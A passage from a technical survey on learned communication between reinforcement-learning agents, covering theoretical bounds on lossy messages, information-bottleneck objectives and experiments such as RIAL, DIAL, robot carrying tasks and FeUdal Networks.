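A message that leaves something out gives the receiver a slightly wrong belief about the situation, and over many steps such errors can accumulate. Chauhan and Bera's second theorem rests on a bound for the belief error e_t at step t,

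e_t ≤ ρ e_{t−1} + ε

where ε is the most that a single message can add. The factor ρ depends on how quickly the environment loses the traces of its past and on how its observations affect the belief. If ρ is below 1, old errors fade and e_t never exceeds ε/(1 − ρ). If they do not fade, e_t can grow to tε. With ε = 0.001 and an episode of 100 steps, the belief errors add up to at most about 0.2 when ρ is 0.5, but to as much as 5.05 when nothing fades. The lost reward accordingly grows in proportion to the length of the episode in the first case, and up to the square of the length in the second.

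The numerical check used a task in which a raised failure flag clears itself with a fixed probability at each step. In the table, an exponent of 1 means linear growth and an exponent of 2 means quadratic growth.

| Chance that the flag clears, per step | ρ | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.20 | 1.079 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.152 |
| 20% | 1.60 | 1.356 |
| 5% | 1.90 | 1.732 |
| 1% | 1.98 | 1.946 |
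| Never | 2.00 | 2.013 |

Growth can be quadratic when ρ is above 1, but isn't guaranteed to be. In a second task, where the receiver tracked a target that jumped around, the exponent stayed near 1.08 even when ρ exceeded 1.

Even when the effects of errors fade, total loss can grow with the square of episode length rather than linearly if undiscounted rewards arrive at every step, because an early mistake can lose more reward in a longer episode. Chauhan and Bera's proof therefore also needs either discounting or a limit on how much one mistake can reduce the reward. An outcome-only reward of 1 or 0 limits that reduction to 1. It also caps the total loss at 1, so the theorem then describes only how fast long episodes approach failure.

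When a manager sends a message every hundred steps, a coarse message does little lasting harm if the worker soon corrects for it using its own observations. The harm lasts if the message sends the worker down a corridor with no way back, because the next message comes too late to undo the mistake.

### When the best code is unique

The 24 perfect codes of the four-room game differ only in which symbol stands for which room. Chauhan and Bera's third theorem gives three conditions under which the same is true of optimal protocols in general. The bit limit must keep the agents below the reward they could reach with a wider channel. The tasks must be diverse enough that merging any two messages would lower the reward by at least some minimum amount. No two different groupings of situations may earn exactly the same reward.

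Even then, the relabelling may depend on anything both agents know. If both count steps, symbol 1 could mean north on odd steps and south on even ones. An outsider looking for one fixed meaning for each symbol would not find it, even though the agents never misunderstand each other.

Chauhan and Bera enumerated all optimal protocols for one small family of problems. Protocols that differ only by relabelling count as one in the last column.

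| Symbols | Bits | Does the limit bind? | Best reward | Distinct optimal protocols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.000 | Yes | 0.950 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.585 | Yes | 0.975 | 2 |
| 4 | 2.000 | No | 1.000 | 1 |

With three symbols, the best code is not unique because of a tie, and the four-room game has more such ties. With three symbols in that game, two rooms must share a symbol. There are six possible pairs, and each gives a success rate of 3/4. Relabelling the symbols cannot turn a code that groups the two northern rooms into one that groups opposite corners. With two symbols, there are seven equally good ways to group the rooms.

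In the theorem, ties are exceptions that almost any small change to the rewards would remove. But a reward of 1 or 0 produces them easily, because every miss scores 0. Suppose that the prize is in the four rooms 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the time. The best three-symbol codes pool the rarest room with one of the others, and all three choices miss the prize 10 per cent of the time. The best code therefore seems least likely to be unique when the channel is narrow and the reward depends only on the outcome. Longer tasks may break some ties, since a worker can recover from some wrong turns more easily than from others. In Chauhan and Bera's robot experiments, relabelling did not make independently learned codes mutually readable, though learned codes need not be optimal.

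### A price per bit

Instead of fixing the number of bits, a designer can charge for each one and let training settle how many are worth having. The objective is then

J − λ I(S; M)

where J is the expected reward, I(S; M) the information that the message carries about the sender's state, and λ the price of one bit in units of reward. Strictly speaking, this breaks the outcome-only condition, because the training signal now depends on the messages too. Unlike a subgoal reward, though, the price does not fix what any message means.

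This is a version of the information bottleneck, which uses information about some relevant variable Y in place of the reward. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) gives the standard form, which is to minimise I(X;T) − βI(T;Y), where T is a compressed version of the data X. A small β then means strong compression. *The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian* (2019) attaches β to the other term, so a large β means strong compression. *On the Information Bottleneck for Stable Variables* (2026) gives an equivalent problem, which is to preserve as much relevant information as possible within a fixed rate R. It also gives the case in which a code that carries nothing is optimal. In the standard form, this happens when β is at most 1, because a message cannot hold more information about Y than about X.

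The direction-and-colour example shows the effect of raising the penalty on communication. The last three columns give the success rate minus the penalty, for codes that always send the same symbol for the same state.

| What the message separates | Bits | Success | Net at λ = 0.1 | Net at λ = 0.3 | Net at λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight combinations | 3 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.10 | −0.20 |
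| Four directions | 2 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| North, east, the rest | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| North, the rest | 0.81 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With any penalty above zero, the best code leaves out the colour. The direction code is best until the penalty reaches 0.375, beyond which sending nothing is better. None of the codes in between is ever best.

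The change is gradual if the manager may choose symbols at random. As the penalty per bit, λ, rises, the best code keeps all four symbols but sends the wrong one more often. Its success rate is 2^(1/λ) / (2^(1/λ) + 3), which is 84 per cent when λ is 0.25 and 57 per cent when λ is 0.5. At the higher penalty the message carries only a third of a bit, although all four symbols still appear equally often.

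In other problems, distinctions appear one after another as the penalty per bit falls. *The information bottleneck method*, which introduced the objective, describes a series of critical values at which the best code splits into a finer one. *The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian* reports that penalty and compression do not correspond one to one and that performance can jump. A designer who raises the penalty in small steps may therefore see no change for a while and then lose the code altogether.

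### Goals that keep the value and lose the action

In many hierarchies the message is a compressed goal, and a common way to learn the compression is to predict value, the return the worker can expect from pursuing that goal from its current state. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) shows that a message learned this way can omit information the worker needs to choose an action. In the paper's simplest example, a worker on a number line can step left or right. Value depends only on the distance to the goal, so a message that gives the distance predicts value perfectly. However, a goal one step to the left and a goal one step to the right produce the same message, so the worker cannot use it to choose a direction.

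They call a goal code Z action-sufficient if I(A; G | S, Z) = 0, where A is the optimal action, G the goal and S the worker's state. Once the worker knows its state and the message, the full goal must have nothing more to add about what to do. For a code that preserves the value V exactly, the information still missing is

I(A; G | S, V) − I(A; Z | S, V)

The first term is the information the goal gives about the action when the value is already known, and the second is how much of that information the code keeps. With a distance code and the two goals equally likely, the first term is 1 bit and the second is zero, so the worker doesn't get the one bit it needs.

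The same objection applies to an earlier rule for narrow channels. *Task-Based Information Compression for Multi-Agent Communication Problems with Channel Rate Constraints* (Mostaani, Vu and colleagues, 2020) groups observations by their value for the task. In the direction example, this would pool all four directions because they are equally valuable. The rule came close to the optimum in the paper's test, where two agents had to meet, presumably because each agent mainly needed to know how far away the other was.

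Hyeon and colleagues tested their idea in a small grid world with two movable cubes, where they could compute every quantity exactly. Across many goal codes, success correlated much more closely with how much action information the code lost than with how much value information it lost. A code that kept only the signs of the displacements, and so discarded the distance to the goal, still tended to succeed.

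They then trained the goal code together with the worker to predict good actions from recorded data. If the prediction loss comes within ε of its minimum, the code loses at most ε of the action information. In simulated robot tasks with three cubes, the success rate was 41 per cent with this code and 16 per cent with a value-based code. With four cubes, the rates were 28 and 1 per cent. Sending the raw subgoal, which omits nothing, reached only 23 per cent with three cubes, because the manager has to predict whatever it sends and the raw subgoal includes a lot of irrelevant detail.

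This work meets only the first of the three conditions. It has a manager and a worker, but the message is a continuous vector with no set limit in bits, and the worker learns from examples of actions at every step. A layered learner rewarded only for outcomes has no such examples, so it must learn from the result alone which distinctions matter.

### Limited codes in organisations

Economists have studied a related problem in firms. *Language and the Theory of the Firm* (Crémer, Garicano and Prat, 2006; journal version 2007) models a salesman who describes customers' problems to an engineer. The two can learn only K words, each covering a set of problems. The engineer must search that set for the actual problem, at a cost that rises with the set's size. The best code uses narrow words for common problems and broad words for rare ones. Suppose there are two words for three problems, which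 make up 60, 20 and 20 per cent of cases, and the cost equals the size of the set. The average cost is 1.4 if the most common problem has its own word and 1.8 if it shares a word with one of the others.

Every problem in this model needs its own solution, so the engineer has to recover exactly what the salesman saw, and the code's precision about each problem should depend only on how often that problem comes up. When many observations call for the same action, the code should be most precise about distinctions that come up often and matter to the receiver.

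The model also applies to layered organisations. If one engineer listens to two salesmen with different customers, and nobody can learn more than K words, all three should share one code suited to the combined customers, because the engineer would otherwise have to split those K words between two codes. Separate departments can keep their own codes if a manager translates between them, which Crémer and colleagues treat as an alternative to a common language. This manager does not plan or set goals. The organisation also chooses its codes deliberately rather than learning them, so the model shows which codes would be efficient, not whether a layered learner would arrive at them.

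### Decoding the observation or the action

If good messages describe the receiver's task, they can carry information even when an outsider cannot decode the sender's observation from them. Suppose that the worker starts each round facing a random direction, which the manager can see, and that the four symbols stand for zero, one, two or three quarter turns to the right. The worker always walks in the correct direction. Yet a probe predicting the prize's compass direction from the symbol alone would score 25 per cent, and a probe for the colour would score 50 per cent, both no better than chance. A probe for the required turn would be correct every time, as would a probe for the compass direction that also received the worker's heading.

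An outsider should therefore test whether messages predict what the receiver ought to do, and give the probe whatever the receiver already knows. The probe may also need the step count, since a symbol's meaning can change with anything both sides can see.

An experimenter can test more directly whether messages are empty, without guessing what they mean, by replacing each message with one from another episode and measuring the success rate. The rate falls only if the original messages carried information that the worker used.

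The theory applies to optimal codes when the limit on message size constrains them. A trained code may be far from optimal or have more symbols than it needs, and its messages can then include facts about the sender's observation that serve no purpose. Since a learned code may mix information about the observation with information about the required action, as in the driving task, it is worth probing for both.

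## Experiments with two agents at the same level

Theory shows which codes would work for a sender and a receiver, but only experiments can show whether neural networks learn them. Most of these experiments use agents of equal rank, so they lack a hierarchy. Many do meet the other two conditions, since they reward only the final result and limit messages to a few bits.

### Early experiments, 1999 to 2011

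Shibata's *Communications that Emerge through Reinforcement Learning Using a (Recurrent) Neural Network* (2017) reviews three studies by his group at Oita University in Japan. In all three, each agent has its own neural network and learns independently. Agents receive a reward or penalty only at the end of an episode, and only for their movements, not their signals.

The 2005 study resembles the four-room game. A sender that cannot move sees where a receiver stands on a ring. It sends two numbers, one after the other, and the receiver then moves. Both get a reward if the receiver ends up close to the sender without overshooting. After training, the receiver got close to the sender in one move from anywhere on the ring, although the numbers followed no obvious pattern. When Shibata added noise to the channel during training, each number settled near one of two extreme values, and together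 the two numbers indicated one of four stretches of the ring. The agents had developed a 2-bit code without any instruction to use discrete symbols.

In the 1999 study, four agents from a pool of eight met at the entrances to four paths. Each broadcast a binary signal three times and then chose between two routes. Neighbours that chose the same route collided and were penalised, while each agent that got through received an individual reward. After training, every combination of four agents avoided collisions. Some agents hardly ever gave up their first choice and others yielded at once, although all had the same kind of network and learning rule.

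The 2011 study used a real robot. The sender received 1,785 pixel values from a camera above the robot and played two tones through a loudspeaker. The receiver picked up the tones with a microphone and turned them into wheel movements. Learning this from scratch was difficult, so the sender first learned to drive the robot directly and then began the communication task with part of the resulting network. The three studies show that such codes can arise from a final reward, but not how often, because Shibata gives no success rates or counts of failed runs.

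### RIAL and DIAL

In 2016 Foerster and colleagues introduced two methods that later experiments still use as baselines. Both rely on Q-learning, in which a network estimates the return Q that each possible choice will bring and the agent usually takes the choice with the highest estimate. In reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), sending a message is one more choice of this kind:

1. The agent's network receives its current observation, the messages that other agents sent one step earlier, and its own last action and message. A recurrent layer keeps a memory of earlier steps.
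2. The network produces one estimate for each action and, separately, one for each message.
3. The agent takes the action and sends the message with the highest estimates, except that it chooses at random 5 per cent of the time.
4. After the episode, training moves each estimate towards the target y = r + γ max Q′, where r is the reward at that step and Q′ stands for the estimates at the next step.

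The error (y − Q)² changes only the network that made the choice. A sender whose partner misread a good message receives a low reward and no other information.

Differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL) gives the sender more to go on:

1. The sender's network produces its action estimates and a real number m.
2. During training, the channel adds random noise to m and squashes the result into the range from 0 to 1.
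3. The receiver's network takes this value as an input, estimates its returns and chooses an action.
4. Training calculates how a slight change in the value would have changed the receiver's squared error, and passes that derivative back to the sender. If the receiver's next message depended on the value, the derivative also includes the effect on whoever received that message.
5. After training, the channel carries 1 if m is above zero and 0 if not.

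Foerster and colleagues explain the advantage with a small example. The sender sees a digit s₁ and the receiver a digit s₂, each 0 or 1. The receiver then chooses an action a, which is 1 or 2, and the reward is

r = (−1)^(s₁ + s₂ + a)

Until a code exists, the reward is +1 half the time and −1 half the time, whatever the sender does. Every message therefore has an estimated return of zero, the sender's average error is also zero, and RIAL has nothing to learn from. In DIAL, the sender's update is proportional to the average of

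(Q − r) × ∂Q/∂m

where Q is the receiver's estimate. Both r and ∂Q/∂m depend on s₂ and a, so their product need not average to zero. Suppose that in an untrained receiver a higher m happens to raise the predicted reward when s₂ + a is even and to lower it when s₂ + a is odd. That prediction is right when s₁ is 0 and wrong when s₁ is 1. The gradient therefore pushes m up for s₁ = 0 and down for s₁ = 1, and a code begins to form before the receiver's actions depend on any message. The receiver's estimates do have to react to m at least slightly, because otherwise ∂Q/∂m is zero. Random initial weights normally see to that.

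One test is a riddle about prisoners who enter a room one at a time, in random order and possibly more than once. Each can see a light switch and set it before leaving, which makes the switch a 1-bit channel. At any visit a prisoner may announce that everyone has now been in the room. A true announcement earns 1, a false one earns -1, and nothing else affects the reward. With three prisoners, both methods found an optimal strategy within 5,000 episodes. In the strategy DIAL found, the switch recorded from the third day on whether one or two prisoners had already visited. With four prisoners, RIAL did no better than agents without a switch, unless all the agents shared a single network.

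In another test, two agents each see a handwritten digit and must name the other's digit at the end of five steps. Each sends one bit per step, and the last bit arrives too late to help, so four bits have to identify one of ten digits. The reward comes only at the final step. RIAL failed, while DIAL learned a binary code for the digits and reached the best possible performance. Sharing one network was again crucial. A manager and a worker usually can't share a network, because they differ in what they see and what they choose.

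DIAL also needed the noise. Without it, messages in the prisoner task clustered around the middle of the range, and the differences between them disappeared when the channel converted them to 0 or 1. Training with noise split the messages into two groups, much as in Shibata's ring.

### Getting both sides started

In *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) attribute RIAL's failures to joint exploration, the need for both agents to try matching changes at the same time.

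In the basic signalling game, chance patterns in the messages are enough to start learning, but Eccles and colleagues observe that in some tasks they are not. If the receiver has one clearly best action without any message, a slight pattern in the messages gives it no reason to change. Suppose the prize in the four-room game is in the north-east room 60 per cent of the time and in each of the other rooms 13.3 per cent of the time. The worker should go south-west on symbol 3 only if the manager sends 3 more than 4.5 times as often when the prize is in the south-west room as when it is in the north-east room. Until then, the worker does best to ignore the symbol. Training programs often add a bonus for random behaviour to encourage exploration, and this pushes the messages back towards randomness.

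Their simplest test takes a single step. The sender sees a handwritten digit and picks one of 20 symbols. The receiver sees the symbol and another digit, and must name the sum of the two digits. Both agents get a reward of 1 for a correct sum and 0 otherwise. A receiver without messages can be right 10 per cent of the time, and none of the 50 runs trained on the reward alone exceeded 20 per cent. During training, the experimenters periodically calculated how much reward each agent could gain from the channel if it responded perfectly to the other's current behaviour. Both figures stayed low throughout.

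They then added two bonuses to the training signal. The signalling bonus rewards a sender for using all its symbols about equally often overall but choosing less randomly in any given situation. The listening bonus rewards a receiver for acting differently from how it would act without the messages. To make this comparison, they ran the receiver's network a second time with the messages blanked out.

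| Added to the task reward | Digit sums: runs above 20 per cent | Treasure Hunt: runs above the best silent run |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 28% |
| Listening bonus | 88% | 64% |
| Signalling bonus | 98% | 84% |
| Both | 100% | 94% |

The measurements on the digit task fit the explanation well. With the listening bonus alone, the sender's possible gain rose before the receiver's, and with the signalling bonus alone, the receiver's rose first. Each bonus gives the other agent something to learn from. Rewarding the sender for its influence on the receiver, by contrast, did not help in any of 50 runs. A sender can influence a receiver with messages unrelated to what the sender sees.

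In Treasure Hunt, one agent can look into several tunnels but never reach the treasure, and the other can reach it but has to search blindly. The first sends one of five symbols at every step. Even with both bonuses, many pairs settled for a code that covered only one tunnel, leaving the second agent to search the others. This is the same partial pooling as in the signalling games. The messages still affected the second agent's behaviour. When the experimenters replaced a typical pair's messages with the symbol for the rightmost tunnel, the second agent reached that tunnel after 36 steps on average instead of 101.

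Treasure Hunt gives a reward for each treasure found during a 500-step episode, so its reward is not outcome-only. The digit task's reward depends only on the outcome, but the bonuses depend on how the agents use messages. Unlike a subgoal reward, the bonuses don't specify what any message means.

In *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders*, Lin, Huh and colleagues (2021) avoid joint exploration by training the sender without reward. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a short code and learns to rebuild the input from that code. Each agent trains one on its own view and broadcasts the code, and the other agents learn from reward how to act on it. The messages therefore depend on what the sender sees even before any agent has learned to act on them.

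In Lin and colleagues' hardest task, two agents must open a red door and then a blue one, while each sees only a three-by-three patch of the grid. The reward is 1 if they open the doors in that order and 0 otherwise, and each message holds 10 bits. Over ten runs per method, the average reward was 0.123 without messages, 0.174 with messages trained on reward, 0.729 with the bonuses of Eccles and colleagues, and 0.984 with autoencoder messages. In two of three tasks, training the autoencoder's messages further on reward made results worse. Lin and colleagues suspect that the reward was too loosely related to what the sender saw and pulled the networks in conflicting directions.

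Outcomes shape only the receiver's half of such a protocol, because the sender never learns from them. Lin and colleagues also warn that the method could fail when agents must choose what to communicate, because it transmits whatever they see. A 10-bit message has room for this, but a shorter one may not.

### Three robot tasks at two bits

A learned code may perform poorly because the channel is too narrow or because training does not find a good way to use it. To distinguish these causes, Chauhan and Bera give an engineered sender and a learned one the same four symbols, or two bits per decision. If the engineered sender succeeds, two bits are enough. Their learned channel is a version of DIAL with vector quantization.

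Besides the driving task, they simulate two carrying tasks. In one, two arms must lift a bar and carry it to one of four targets, but only one arm has information about the target. They call this task partially coupled, because each arm affects the other only through friction with the bar. In the other, two humanoids carry a box by fixed handles, so every movement of one body acts on the other. Again, only one has information about the destination. An oracle condition, in which the message has no bit limit, serves as an upper bound on performance.

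| | Driving, no coupling | Two arms, partial coupling | Two humanoids, rigid coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, oracle | 1.000 | 0.984 | 1.000 |
| Success, engineered 2-bit sender | 0.999 | 0.936 | 1.000 |
| Success, learned 2-bit sender | 0.983 | 0.562 | 1.000 |
| Success, silent | 0.000 | 0.494 | 0.999 |
| Reward for success | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Reward per metre of progress | 0.35 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
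| Reward per metre of lift | none | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Cost per step | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Penalty for dropping the object | none | 0.25 | 0.30 |

Every success figure is an average over 25 training runs. The results distinguish the engineered sender from the learned one only on the task with the two arms. There, average success was 0.441 higher with the engineered sender than in silence, but only 0.068 higher with the learned sender, a difference well within chance (p = 0.40). Individual runs tended to do either well or badly, which these averages don't show. In the middle half of the runs, average success was 1.000 with the engineered sender, 0.482 with the learned one and 0.368 in silence.

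A weak learning method does not fully explain the gap between the learned and engineered senders. RIAL reached 0.691 in the two-arm task, which was better than silence but 0.245 below the engineered sender. A noisy variant of DIAL reached 0.486. In 11 runs, switching to a learning algorithm that uses both agents' information to estimate future rewards during training left the gap about as wide. Because RIAL did better than silence, Chauhan and Bera's finding that learned messages do no better than silence applies to their own channel and not to every learned one.

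The RIAL result is also surprising because passing gradients between agents was a clear advantage in the 2016 experiments. In the driving task at 2 bits, RIAL again did slightly better than Chauhan and Bera's channel, with 0.998 against 0.983. The bonuses and the autoencoder, which were designed to fix RIAL's failures, both did worse than RIAL, at 0.931. Chauhan and Bera used their own versions of these methods, and the driving task may be too easy for RIAL to need them. Still, the ranking of methods doesn't seem to carry over from one task to another.

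None of the three tasks has an outcome-only reward. In the two-arm task, the agents earn about 0.26 for moving the bar the 0.22 metres from the centre of the ring to a target, about 0.10 for lifting it the required 0.16 metres, and 1.0 for success. The learned sender failed even with a reward for progress. An outcome-only reward would probably have made the search harder, but shaping can also draw agents into habits that stop short of success, as when the silent vehicle learned to stand still.

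### Starting with a trained receiver

A learned sender can fall short because the channel cannot represent a good code, because training never finds one, or because training finds one and then loses it. To tell these cases apart, Chauhan and Bera started new learned runs from the final networks of the engineered runs. Only the receiver learns in an engineered run, so the new runs began with a receiver that already responded to messages and a sender that had no code.

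Success in the two-arm task rose from 0.562 to 0.857. Of the 25 runs, 16 improved, 7 stayed the same and 2 got worse. The remaining gap to the engineered sender is 0.079, which could be due to chance, although the true gap could be as large as 0.155.

The new runs found a good code with the same four symbols, so the channel can evidently represent one, and the code survived further training. Chauhan and Bera therefore conclude that the original runs failed because the agents did not find such a code from scratch. This agrees with the results of Eccles and colleagues, whose bonuses also worked by giving one side a responsive partner.

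Chauhan and Bera accept that two confounds inflate the improvement of 0.295, but hold that their argument by elimination does not depend on the size of the improvement. First, besides a receiver that listens, the new runs inherited both arms' ability to move the bar and the network that estimates future rewards. Second, the new runs had 15 million steps of training on top of the 15 million in the engineered runs.

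That argument shows that the original runs did not find a solution in 15 million steps, but not that the code was the only thing they failed to find. They had to learn to carry the bar at the same time, and as the four-room game shows, an unreliable worker makes good and bad messages hard to tell apart. The engineered runs learned to carry the bar within 15 million steps, but learning to carry and finding a code together may take longer than either one alone. A run with trained arms and a receiver that had never received a message would distinguish a failure to find a code from a need for more time to learn both, as would a run from scratch with 30 million steps. Chauhan and Bera report neither, and they name longer training among the most important open questions. In these experiments, the learned channel typically used a single symbol for the first 2 million steps, and a channel that looked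 like a failure, with a success rate of 0.38, could reach 0.98 by 13 million steps.

### Codes that only one partner can use

Learned codes succeeded in the driving task, but success fell from 0.980 to 0.144 in cross-play, where a vehicle receives messages in another run's code. The scripted vehicle, which uses no messages and always heads for the same sector, succeeded more often (0.242).

If the codes differed only in which symbol stood for which sector, a translation table would recover the loss. The best single table for each pair recovered 17.3 per cent of it, which corresponds to a success rate of about 0.29. Tables that could change with the context, as the theory of optimal codes allows, recovered 14.7 per cent, and a scrambled control recovered 8.6 per cent. The experiment did not test the context-dependent tables fairly, because most episodes ended before reaching two of the four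 contexts, which left fewer than ten steps of data per pair in each of those two. Even so, at least 77 per cent of the loss remained under any translation Chauhan and Bera could construct. The codes therefore seem to differ in how they divide up situations, not only in how they label them. That would fit the finding that each code mixes the goal's sector with the direction in which the vehicle has to turn.

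An outsider's decoder also failed to transfer between runs. The probe for the goal sector beat the constant guess, which was right 44.5 per cent of the time, on messages from its own run. On another run's messages, it was right only 27.1 per cent of the time, or 41.6 per cent after translation.

### Signals through bodies and movement

The two humanoids succeeded 99.9 per cent of the time without any messages, and the oracle did not do noticeably better. Chauhan and Bera attribute this to the handles, which they say act as a side channel because the humanoid that doesn't know the destination can feel where its partner is going. The result is consistent with this explanation but cannot confirm it, because the partner may be able to pull both of them to the destination without passing any information.

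The gain from engineered messages was 0.76 in the driving task, measured against the scripted vehicle, 0.44 with two arms and 0.001 with two humanoids. The gain falls as the coupling gets tighter, but the tasks also differ in their robots, goals and rewards. The two-arm task would allow a cleaner test. In the version described above, Chauhan and Bera remove the bar's position and the partner's hand from one arm's input, because an arm that sees the bar can follow it without a message. Restoring that input would isolate the effect of the side channel, but they have not run that version. The evolved e-puck robots provide more direct evidence that side channels displace messages, because their signal disappeared once the same information was available elsewhere.

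Movement can also be the only signal the agents have. In *Low-Bandwidth Communication Emerges Naturally in Multi-Agent Learning Systems* (Grupen, Lee and Selman, 2020), simulated predators chase a faster prey without any message channel. Each predator sees the positions and headings of all the others, so only its teammates' next moves are hidden from it. At low speeds, the trained predators caught the prey more often than either a scripted encirclement or predators trained without a view of their teammates. Grupen and colleagues infer that the predators inform each other through their positions. But a predator that can't see its teammates also can't spread out around the prey, so its poorer results can't be attributed to the loss of signalling alone.

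In *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling*, Grupen, Lee and Selman (2022) rewarded pursuers only for capturing their target. Untrained pursuers almost never do this, and ordinary training failed. The pursuers first had to practise pursuit individually and start with a speed advantage that shrank over time. After this curriculum, they could catch a target moving at twice their speed, while the comparison methods failed once the pursuers' speed fell to 80 per cent of the target's. One pursuer's position influenced another's behaviour by up to 0.375 bits per step, against at most 0.15 for the comparison methods. This measure would presumably also count pursuers merely keeping their distance from each other.

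A manager and worker that share a physical space may therefore still communicate when the message channel is closed. Someone who reads only their messages could also miss much of their communication.

### When learned codes win

Engineered codes do not always outperform learned ones. *From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025) reports success rates above 95 per cent with learned communication. In *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon* (2026), agents with an emergent code outperformed agents with a predefined one. A probe decoded the emergent code with 58 per cent accuracy, compared with 25 per cent by chance.

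The second result is consistent with Chauhan and Bera's, because how well an engineered code works depends on what its designer chose to send. Their tasks have four hidden values and four symbols, so a code with one symbol per value loses nothing important. With more hidden values than symbols, the designer must decide which values to merge and may choose badly. For example, a pair given a code for the prize's colour and axis would do worse than any pair that learned to send directions.

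*Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* gives a contrary example. In its engineered method, each agent uses a learned model of the world to simulate where its own policy will take it, and sends a summary of that plan. In a grid world, learned messages were workable while the task was simple, but as the task grew more complex, the engineered ones did better and needed less training. Chauhan and Bera object that the two channels differ in width. The learned sender had one binary symbol per step, while the engineered message was a continuous vector of unstated length. The comparison therefore cannot show whether the learned sender failed to find a good code or had too narrow a channel for one. The engineered message also differs in content, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of content from that of width.

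### What differs between the tasks

The experiments give conflicting results on how well a sender can learn from reward alone. The table below compares methods that treat messages as ordinary choices with methods that give the sender or receiver extra help.

| Task | Reward | Bits per message | Reward alone | With help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three prisoners | End only | 1 | Optimal | Optimal, learned faster (DIAL) |
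| Digits over five steps | End only | 1 | Failed | Optimal (DIAL) |
| Digit sums | End only, one step | 4.3 | 0% of runs used the channel | 100% (both bonuses) |
| Two doors | End only | 10 | 0.174 | 0.984 (autoencoder) |
| Treasure Hunt | At each find | 2.3 | 28% of runs beat silence | 94% (both bonuses) |
| Driving | Shaped | 2 | 0.998 | 0.931 (bonuses or autoencoder) |
| Two arms | Shaped | 2 | 0.691 | 0.857 (trained receiver) |

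The timing of the reward fits the pattern somewhat better than channel width does. Of the four tasks with a reward only at the end, reward alone solved just the three-prisoner task, which is tiny and lasts at most six steps. Channel width does not explain the pattern, because reward alone was enough with 1 bit in that task and almost useless with 10 bits in the two-door task.

The tasks also differ in how much the receiver can achieve without listening. In the driving task, it can do little, and turning the right way in response to a symbol earns reward within moments. In the two-arm task, silent runs already succeed about half the time, far more often than guessing among four targets would. The arm that knows the target presumably learns to pull the bar there largely by itself, which leaves less to gain from a code. The reward for progress is also smaller in the two-arm task, at about 0.26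 for the whole distance to a target, compared with about 0.67 for the 1.9 metres to a goal sector in the driving task. Chauhan and Bera do not report a driving run without the progress reward, so it is unknown how much of RIAL's 0.998 depends on it.

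## Experiments with a manager and a worker

In most hierarchies, a subgoal reward fixes what the manager's messages mean, so the experiments cannot show whether the manager and worker would have invented a code themselves. Experiments in which the subgoal reward was removed or never used are more informative.

### Goals as directions

In FeUdal Networks, which Vezhnevets and colleagues built for video games and 3D mazes, each level has its own learning rule and no gradient passes from the worker to the manager. One cycle runs as follows:

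1. The manager computes an internal state s_t from the screen and emits a goal g_t, which is a direction in the space of such states.
2. The worker receives the sum of the latest goals, which a learned linear map reduces to 16 numbers, and chooses its actions.
3. After c = 10 steps, the state has moved by s_{t+c} − s_t. Training then adjusts the manager's goal in proportion to (R_t − V_t) × ∇ cos(s_{t+c} − s_t, g_t), where R_t is the return from step t onwards and V_t is the manager's own estimate of it.
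4. The worker learns from the game's reward plus the bonus for moving in the directions of recent goals.

Step 3 turns the goal towards the direction in which the state moved if the game goes better than the manager predicted, and away from that direction if it goes worse. The manager learns from the game's reward alone, but its update treats the goal as a direction from the start, whether or not the worker followed it. The designers therefore define a goal as a direction in both the worker's bonus and the manager's update. They don't specify what a given direction corresponds to in the game, because the manager also learns the space of states.

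The method worked well on Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which a player must make a long series of moves before scoring any points. FeUdal Networks solved the first room in fewer than 200 million training steps, while a network without a hierarchy needed more than 300 million. FeUdal Networks later scored up to 2,600 points. To see what the goals referred to, Vezhnevets and colleagues searched for the later frame that best matched each goal's direction. The matches were concentrated at a few useful places, including the ladder and the key, which the designers of an earlier system had chosen by hand as subgoals. The experimenters could interpret the goals this way because they already knew the rule that connects a goal to a movement, which an outsider with only the 16 numbers would have had to find first.

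### Without the subgoal reward

Vezhnevets and colleagues argued that the manager's goals would lose their meaning if the whole system were trained on the task reward, and they built such a system for comparison. It has the same networks, but the worker receives no bonus and the manager learns from gradients passed back through the worker's actions. This version worked "to some degree" but scored significantly lower than the full system.

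The comparison shows that the full system learns better, but it doesn't show whether the goals in the reduced system meant anything. It measured only game scores, and a system can score badly even if its code is readable. It also changed both the worker's bonus and the manager's learning rule, so the learning rule may explain part of the reduced system's lower scores. A separate experiment varied only the weight of the bonus, from 0 to 1. Higher weights went with higher scores in Gravitar and Amidar, while in other games the best weight could be below 1. The bonus therefore seems to help more in some games than in others.

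Training the worker on the bonus alone, without the game's reward, also lowered scores, though less than the other changes to the goals and their training did. The worker evidently benefits from the game's reward as well as the bonus for following its goals. None of these versions meets the outcome-only condition, because the games award points during play, and none has a narrow channel.

Vezhnevets and colleagues report that options trained from the environment's reward alone tend to collapse, so that either a single option does the whole task or the upper policy switches options at every step. In the first case, the manager's message carries no information, which is complete pooling. In the second, the manager sends plenty of information but is effectively choosing the worker's actions, since an option that lasts one step is hardly more than an action.

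When both levels see the same screen, either collapse can happen without reducing reward. A single option can then do everything that a manager and several options could do together. Option-critic's published scores on four Atari games fit this account, as they were similar to those of an agent without options. In the four-room game, a worker with a single option would find the prize only one time in four, and a manager that sends one symbol per episode could not direct every step. Private information and infrequent messages should therefore protect a hierarchy from both collapses, although the Atari experiments do not test this.

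Designers usually prevent collapse by adding a term to the training objective that favours several long-lasting options. Like the bonuses of Eccles and colleagues, this term does not specify what the messages mean, but the system is then no longer trained only on outcomes.

### Twelve landmarks and an assigned code

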